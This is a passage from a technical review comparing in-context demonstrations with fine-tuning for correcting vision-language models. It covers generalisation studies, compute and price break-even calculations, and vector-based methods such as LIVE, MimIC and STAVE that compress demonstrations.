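The researchers also found a way to improve fine-tuning. They gave a model the training set in its prompt, had it write out reversals and deductions, and added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set often did better than putting the original set in the prompt. A developer correcting a VLM could try the same thing by having the model turn each leg-counting example into related questions, such as whether the animal has a leg missing.

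Ghosh and colleagues reached a different result with artificial languages. In each language, a grammar defines which strings of symbols are correct, for instance by allowing one unit to appear only as "3 1" or "1 2 3". The researchers gave 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters the same correct strings, either as demonstrations or as training data. They then tested whether each model assigned higher probability to new correct strings than to strings with a single error. This avoids comparing raw probabilities, which depend on what else is in the prompt. For each method, they used the best number of passes or repetitions.

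Fine-tuning usually worked better than demonstrations in the prompt on new strings from the same language. Every fine-tuned model separated correct from incorrect strings almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.99) after enough training strings, such as 512. With up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt, the average AUC ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Demonstrations also worked worse when the symbols were tokens that were rare in the model's original training data, even though the grammar was the same.

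When the researchers changed the grammar after the learning stage, the two methods did about equally well, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. The researchers still recommend demonstrations for unfamiliar languages because they leave the model's weights unchanged. That may be good advice for avoiding forgetting, but the accuracy results don't show an advantage for demonstrations.

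The two studies reach different results partly because they test different kinds of generalisation. New strings from the same grammar follow the pattern in the examples. Training can learn that pattern through many small adjustments, and more examples make it clearer. In a reversal test, the model must state a known fact in a new form. When the fact is in the prompt, the model can read it and reason from it, whereas ordinary training mainly makes the original wording more probable. If the grammar changes and no new examples are shown, neither method has any evidence of the change, so equal results are unsurprising. The models also differ, and the small ones Ghosh and colleagues used, which had no instruction tuning, may be worse than Gemini at using a prompt.

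By this reasoning, fine-tuning should do well when later questions have the same form as the leg-counting examples. Demonstrations in the prompt may have an advantage when users ask for something that follows from the examples but looks different. No matched experiment on VLMs has tested this prediction.

### New rules and new appearances

The training method also affects generalisation. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual method of instruction tuning, with reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, but did not test demonstrations.

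In one task, the model sees four playing cards and has to combine their values to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test with a new rule. In the other task, the model follows a route through street photographs. It learns to answer with compass directions and then has to use "left" and "right". Separate tests keep the rule but change the appearance, from black suits to red ones or from New York to other cities.

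| Test with pictures | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, new kind of direction | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards, new colour of suit | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

SFT made the model worse in all four tests, and reinforcement learning made it better. The text-only versions showed the same pattern, with SFT reducing accuracy on the new kind of direction from 80.8% to 1.3%. The test in new cities has only 18 routes, but the difference is still large. The original model completed 3 routes, the SFT model 2 and the reinforcement learning model 14.

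The title overstates the result somewhat. Reinforcement learning gained only three points on the new card values, so it hardly taught the model to apply an unfamiliar rule. It also needed a first round of SFT, because the model did not otherwise produce answers in a usable form. The two methods also used different information. SFT trained the model to imitate given solutions, while reinforcement learning used repeated attempts by the model and feedback on whether they succeeded. Some of the advantage may come from that feedback and from practice on the model's own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that such practice reduces forgetting.

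A developer could probably reduce the damage from SFT by varying the rules and wording in the training data. For leg-counting, the data would include several forms of question.

### Can demonstrations replace instruction tuning?

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, argued that demonstrations can achieve much of what instruction tuning does in text models. They compared Llama-2-7B with its tuned chat version, one token at a time. The two models ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions. The differences were mostly stylistic, such as opening phrases and safety disclaimers, which suggested that tuning had added little knowledge.

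URIAL is a fixed prompt with general instructions and three carefully written examples. With this prompt, the untuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat their tuned versions on 1,000 questions, according to AI judges.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* On MT-Bench, a test of conversations with follow-up questions, URIAL did worse than instruction tuning, especially with more capable models. The settings for sampling the model's answers strongly affected performance. Adding well-chosen demonstrations brought the untuned models closer to the tuned ones but generally didn't close the gap. However, the tuned models had learned from far more examples. When the researchers gave both methods the same small number of high-quality examples, demonstrations were a reasonable alternative to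 tuning.

High agreement in the token comparison also doesn't show that the remaining differences are only stylistic. A single different token can decide whether an answer is right, as when a model writes "two legs" instead of "three legs".

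## What each correction costs, and how demonstrations can be compressed

Demonstrations take few resources to set up but make every request longer. Fine-tuning takes more at the start but doesn't lengthen the prompt. Which method uses fewer resources overall depends mostly on how many questions the corrected model has to answer.

### Labels and tests

The first expense is labelling the examples. Sun and colleagues paid about 30 cents for each human preference. At that price, labelling 5,000 leg-counting pictures for fine-tuning would cost $1,500, while labelling 16 demonstrations for a prompt would cost about $5. Much of that saving disappears if the developer retrieves different demonstrations for each question, because retrieval also needs a large labelled pool.

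Both corrections also need testing, and trying out several sets of demonstrations can take more computation than training does, as the figures below show.

### A break-even calculation

By a common rule of thumb, a language model with $N$ parameters performs about $2N$ arithmetic operations for each token of the prompt, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training takes about $6N$ per token, because it also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight affected the loss. LoRA skips the part of this work that calculates gradients for the frozen weights, so it takes closer to $4N$ in total. The rule excludes the vision encoder and the operations that compare tokens with one another, which grow faster than the length of the prompt.

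Suppose a developer trains on $E$ examples for $e$ passes, or puts $k$ demonstrations in every prompt, and each example takes $t$ tokens. The two costs are equal after $Q$ queries:

$$Q=\frac{6N\cdot E\,t\,e}{2N\cdot k\,t}=\frac{3Ee}{k}$$

Training on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens for three passes takes 90 million $N$ operations. Sixteen demonstrations of 1,000 tokens add 32,000 $N$ operations to each query. Training therefore uses less total compute after about 2,800 queries, which a busy application could receive within an hour.

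The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Queries before training becomes cheaper |
|---|---|
| None | 2,800 |
| LoRA instead of full training | 1,900 |
| Ten training runs to find good settings | 28,000 |
| Four rounds of retraining a year | 11,250 a year |
| Demonstrations of 300 tokens, training examples still 1,000 | 9,400 |
| Reused demonstrations at a tenth of the full cost | 28,000 |
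| Training on the same 16 examples that would go in the prompt | 9 |

Both corrections use the same examples only in the last row. Training on a handful of pictures takes very little computation, so in that case saving computation is hardly a reason to prefer demonstrations.

Computation is also a small part of the cost in the original example. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the 90 million $N$ operations of the training run come to 7.2 × 10¹⁷. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in half an hour, which probably costs a few dollars, compared with $1,500 for the labels. At the same speed, the 16 demonstrations add about 0.6 seconds to each query. Testing each of ten sets of demonstrations on 1,000 questions would take 320 million $N$ operations, more than three times the computation of the training run.

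### Caching, resolution and retraining

Prompt caching can remove most of the repeated work. A language model processes its input from left to right, so its internal results for demonstrations at the start of a prompt do not depend on the question that follows. A provider can store these results and reuse them. By the rule of thumb, the demonstrations then cost nothing after the first query. In practice, the model still has to draw on the stored results for every new token, and they take up memory. Ding, Shi and Zhang give the size of the store in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026):

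$$\text{stored numbers}=2\times\text{layers}\times\text{tokens}\times\text{key-value heads}\times\text{head dimension}$$

For a model with 32 layers, eight key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, the cached keys and values for 16,000 tokens of demonstrations contain about 1.05 billion numbers, which take up 2.1 gigabytes at two bytes each. All requests that begin with the same demonstrations can share one copy.

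Caching only works if those demonstrations and their order stay the same. Retrieval usually changes them for each question, so a developer often has to choose between a cheaper, cached prompt and demonstrations that better match the question. Caching may also not help an application with few users if the stored copy expires between requests.

Image resolution affects both corrections. At the default settings of Qwen2.5-VL, Ding and colleagues found a median of 345 tokens per image for OK-VQA and 1,610 for VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people. Sixteen demonstrations would take about 5,500 image tokens for OK-VQA and 25,800 for VizWiz. Shrinking all the pictures reduces the compute for training and prompting in the same proportion, so the break-even point changes little unless the developer shrinks only the demonstrations. Smaller pictures may also lose detail needed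 for counting legs.

When developers switch to a new model, they have to repeat any fine-tuning, but they can reuse their demonstrations in the new model's prompt, though they need to test them again.

### Access and prices

A developer can fine-tune an open model freely, but a closed one only if its provider allows it. OpenAI and Google have allowed it for some models that accept images, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the thyroid study fine-tuned. A provider may not offer fine-tuning for its newer models, and a service that accepts text for training may not accept images.

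Customers of these services pay list prices, which need not follow the number of operations. In the example, training uses 15 million tokens and the demonstrations use 16,000 per query, so the break-even point is

$$Q=\frac{15{,}000{,}000}{16{,}000}\times\frac{\text{price of a training token}}{\text{price of a prompt token}}\approx 940\times\text{price ratio}$$

If a training token costs three times as much as a prompt token, the answer is again about 2,800 queries, and if it costs ten times as much, about 9,400.

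A provider may also charge more for using a fine-tuned model. If the surcharge is 50% and each question takes 1,000 tokens, the surcharge equals the price of 500 ordinary tokens, far less than the price of 16,000 tokens of demonstrations. But if cached demonstrations are billed at a tenth of the normal price, they cost as much as 1,600 ordinary tokens, and the surcharge cancels almost a third of the saving from leaving them out.

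### Measured delay and memory

Ding and colleagues measured the computing resources that demonstrations require without caching. They ran Idefics2, an 8-billion-parameter model that uses only 64 tokens per image, on one H200 chip.

| Idefics2 on VQAv2 questions | Prompt tokens | Delay before the first token | Time per further token | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 128 | 98 ms | 23.9 ms | 16.5 GiB |
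| 8 demonstrations | 1,026 | 1,430 ms | 24.0 ms | 29.8 GiB |
| 32 demonstrations | 3,717 | 5,877 ms | 26.1 ms | 68.7 GiB |
| LoRA, as a separate adapter | 128 | 116 ms | 33.6 ms | 16.5 GiB |

With 32 demonstrations, the prompt was 29 times as long but the delay was 60 times as long, so the token count understates the wait. One likely reason is that the vision encoder also has to process every demonstration image. Almost all of the delay comes before the answer begins, so demonstrations slow one-word answers proportionally more than long descriptions.

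LoRA has the opposite pattern. It adds little delay at first, but each token then takes 41% longer. Merging the adapter into the main weights would remove this overhead.

### Storing the effect of demonstrations

Several methods try to keep the effect of demonstrations without their tokens. They rely on a property of attention that Jiang and colleagues use to derive their method, MimIC. Let $a_q$ be what one attention head produces for a token when it can draw only on the question and its image, and let $a_D$ be what it would produce if it could draw only on the demonstrations. With both in the prompt, it produces

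$$a_q+\mu\,(a_D-a_q),\qquad \mu=\frac{Z_D}{Z_D+Z_q}$$

$Z_D$ and $Z_q$ are the total unnormalised attention weights on the demonstrations and on the question. If $Z_D$ is three times $Z_q$, then $\mu$ is 0.75, and the demonstrations move the result three quarters of the way from $a_q$ to $a_D$.

Demonstrations shift the model's internal vectors. A developer can calculate one vector, store it and add it for every question, but this only approximates the shift, because the shift varies with the question and the choice of demonstrations, and also changes what later layers receive.

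The simplest approach, from research on text models, takes one vector from a prompt with demonstrations and inserts it into a prompt without them. This works poorly for visual questions. On VQAv2, Jiang and colleagues found that such a "task vector" raised IDEFICS-9B's accuracy from 29.3% to 43.7%, while 32 demonstrations raised it to 56.2%. The vector reduced Idefics2's accuracy from 55.4% to 47.1%. One vector may be too crude for a dataset that mixes counting, naming and yes/no questions. Peng, Hao and colleagues (2024) found in *LIVE* that IDEFICS-9B with a task vector answered "yes" or "no" to 111 questions that asked for something else, compared with five without it.

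### Multimodal task vectors

Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, store many vectors instead of one. They run the model on 100 prompts, each with four different demonstrations and a question, and average what each attention head produces at the last token. They then use another 100 examples to search for the heads where inserting these averages makes the right answers most probable. For each new question, they insert the stored averages in those heads, without changing the model's weights.

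The method gives the model information from 400 demonstrations, far more than most prompts could hold. On VizWiz, VILA-1.5-8B scored 28.0% without demonstrations, 44.2% with eight and 55.2% with the stored vectors. Idefics2 scored 31.3%, 43.8% and 52.5% in the same three conditions. The gains on OK-VQA were much smaller, with Idefics2 rising from 52.4% to 53.0%. Many VizWiz questions cannot be answered from their photographs, so part of the gain on VizWiz may come from learning to reply "unanswerable".

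These comparisons favour the vectors, because they drew on 500 labelled examples in all, while the prompts held at most eight. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 500 VizWiz examples. The model is Qwen-VL-7B in their table but VILA in their text. According to the table, fine-tuning raised accuracy on VizWiz from 35.2% to 62.0%, compared with 45.6% for stored vectors, but lowered accuracy on OK-VQA from 58.6% to 25.1%. Stored vectors scored 62.0% on OK-VQA, but they apparently came from OK-VQA examples, so this does not show that vectors made for one dataset work on another.

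A successor, *Where and What Matters* (2025), replaces parts of this procedure. It finds the heads by measuring how strongly demonstrations affect each one, then uses reinforcement learning to choose which values from a bank of recorded ones to insert.

### LIVE

Peng and colleagues train the vectors instead of averaging them. Their method, LIVE (Learnable In-Context Vector), adds one vector $v_l$ with a strength $\alpha_l$ to the output $h_l$ of each layer:

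$$h_l'=h_l+\alpha_l v_l$$

IDEFICS-9B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so LIVE trains 32 × 4,097 = 131,104 numbers. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Take a question from the training set and put 32 randomly chosen demonstrations before it.
2. Run the unchanged model on this prompt and record the probabilities it gives to possible answers.
3. Run the model on the question alone, with the current vectors added.
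4. Adjust the vectors to bring the second set of probabilities closer to the first and to make the correct answer more probable.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{with demonstrations}}\,\|\,p_{\text{with vectors}}\big)+\lambda\,\big(-\log p_{\text{with vectors}}(\text{correct answer})\big)$$

The demonstrations change from question to question, so the vectors can reduce the loss only by capturing what different sets of demonstrations have in common. That should make the result depend less on which demonstrations are chosen.

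With 8,000 training examples, LIVE scored 58.5% on VQAv2 and 50.1% on OK-VQA, about two points more on each than the model scored with 32 demonstrations in the prompt. It needed about one twenty-fifth of the computation per question and one eighth of the time. Training the vectors only on correct answers gave 41.6% accuracy on VQAv2, while training them only to imitate the model's behaviour with demonstrations gave 54.8%.

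LIVE uses less computation per question, but one pass through its 8,000 training examples requires running 8,000 prompts with 32 demonstrations each. It therefore reduces total computation only if the application then answers more than about 8,000 questions.

Peng and colleagues overstate the difference in training data when they report that LIVE needs 500 examples and LoRA needs 8,000. With 500 examples, LIVE beat a single demonstration on OK-VQA, but it needed about 4,000 to match or beat 32 demonstrations. The comparison also used an unusually weak form of LoRA, added only to the output head of the last layer. When Jiang and colleagues put LoRA into all the attention layers and trained both methods on 1,000 examples, LoRA did slightly better on VQAv2 (55.6% against 53.7%) and OK-VQA (47.1% against 46.1%), while LIVE remained clearly ahead on captions.

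### MimIC and the two-vector method

MimIC follows the attention formula more closely. It trains a separate vector $v$ for each attention head and lets the strength of the shift depend on the question:

$$a_q+\tilde\mu(q)\,v$$

It also trains the model to match the internal vectors it has with demonstrations at every layer, as well as its final probabilities. With 1,000 training examples, IDEFICS-9B reached 59.6% on VQAv2 and 52.1% on OK-VQA, and training on 200 examples was enough to beat 32 demonstrations. Using the same strength for every question reduced the VQAv2 score to 58.0%, so varying it by question helps slightly.

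Compression can avoid some of the harm that demonstrations do. With four real demonstrations, 7.2% of IDEFICS-9B's captions contained an invented object. When MimIC imitated four demonstrations, the share was 5.4%, slightly lower than with no examples, and recall was about the same as with the real demonstrations. This may be because averaging over many sets of demonstrations removes objects that the model would otherwise copy from a particular set.

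The newest method, STAVE (Structured Task Adaptation via Embeddings), needs only two vectors. Ding and colleagues add them to the input before the first layer, so that they can influence every layer after it. The "readout" vector goes to the last token of the prompt and to the words that introduce the answer, such as "Answer:". The "context" vector goes to most of the rest of the question and its image. Each is divided among its tokens:

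$$E_t'=E_t+\frac{w}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $E_t$ is a token's input vector, $w$ is the readout or context vector, and $n$ is the number of tokens that share it.

A measurement on Idefics2 before training shows why one shared vector would do worse. It would have applied 61% of the change to image tokens, although adjusting them had almost no effect on the answer, and less than 2% to the readout tokens, which accounted for 76% of the total effect.

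STAVE trains on correct answers, using prompts both with and without demonstrations, while LIVE and MimIC train the model to imitate its own output when its prompt includes demonstrations. The table shows results for Idefics2. Every trained method learned from the same 1,000 examples, which also supplied the demonstrations.

| Idefics2-8B | Trained numbers | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | Caption CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
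| No demonstrations | 0 | 47.6% | 29.5% | 80.5 |
| Best of 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations | 0 | 67.6% | 57.4% | 129.5 |
| LoRA | 17.6 million | 71.1% | 59.2% | 132.8 |
| LIVE | 131,104 | 69.7% | 58.2% | 128.2 |
| MimIC | 263,168 | 71.3% | 59.7% | 132.4 |
| STAVE | 8,192 | 73.4% | 61.0% | 134.2 |

All four trained methods beat demonstrations on both question sets, but by only a few points. The researchers picked each method's best training pass by its score on the evaluation data, which slightly inflates the trained methods' results.

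Object hallucination also fell in this model. Invented objects appeared in 3.4% of captions without demonstrations, 3.1% with eight demonstrations, 2.5% after LoRA training and 2.2% with STAVE. LoRA did slightly better than demonstrations on the same model and pool of examples, but it learned from 1,000 captions, while each prompt contained eight.

For three newer models, Ding and colleagues chose the training pass on separate data. The table shows accuracy on OK-VQA.

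| Model | No demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | LIVE | MimIC | STAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 19.4% | 47.4% | 50.0% | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5% | 43.0% | 55.3% | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| Idefics3-8B | 45.2% | 45.9% | 39.3% | 57.2% | 58.7% |

STAVE and MimIC carry over well to these models, but LIVE does not always. STAVE is the smallest method but not always the best. On VizWiz with Qwen2.5-VL, MimIC scored 73.4% and STAVE 71.3%.

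STAVE took no more time per question than the unmodified Idefics2. LIVE and MimIC had nearly the same delay before the first token, but took 15% and 32% longer, respectively, for each later token because they add calculations inside the model's layers.

### What a vector can store

Rostami, who proposes a similar vector, points out the main limit, which is that a vector copied from a model's behaviour with demonstrations is useful only if the demonstrations themselves help. This matters most for small models. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, small models often gained little from demonstrations and sometimes lost accuracy, and a perfect copy would reproduce those losses.

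Vectors trained on correct answers can do better than demonstrations. In Qwen2.5-VL, four demonstrations reduced accuracy on OK-VQA by 11.5 points, while STAVE raised it by 10.4. But even these vectors seem mainly to bring out what the model has already learned. In 10% to 58% of test prompts, depending on the model and dataset, the correct first token ranked highest in one of the later layers, but the unmodified model did not output it. STAVE recovered most of these answers, some of which needed little more than the right format. Without the vectors, LLaVA began 99% of its VQAv2 replies with a formatting token instead of an answer.

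Besides fixing the format, the context vector reduces false "yes" answers. With the readout vector alone, Idefics2 answered "yes" to 45% of the yes/no questions whose answer was "no". Adding the context vector reduced this to 26%, and the model still answered "yes" about as often when that was correct. This suggests that such vectors could reduce object hallucination in yes/no questions. However, none of these studies used counterfactual images, so it is unknown whether a stored vector would get a model to count the peacock's third leg.

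Multimodal task vectors resemble ordinary demonstrations because they only reuse the model's activations. LIVE, MimIC and STAVE are small forms of fine-tuning. They need labelled data and a training run, but the developer can remove the vectors as easily as a LoRA adapter. All four methods require access to the model's internals, which rules out most closed models.

Compression also takes away some of the control that demonstrations give users. A user can read a demonstration, spot a wrong label and correct it, but cannot do that with a vector of 8,192 numbers. Some vectors even stop new demonstrations from working. After MimIC training, LLaVA's captions scored 134.6 on CIDEr without demonstrations but 3.3 with one in the prompt. STAVE's training includes prompts with demonstrations, and its score fell only from 138.8 to 133.9.
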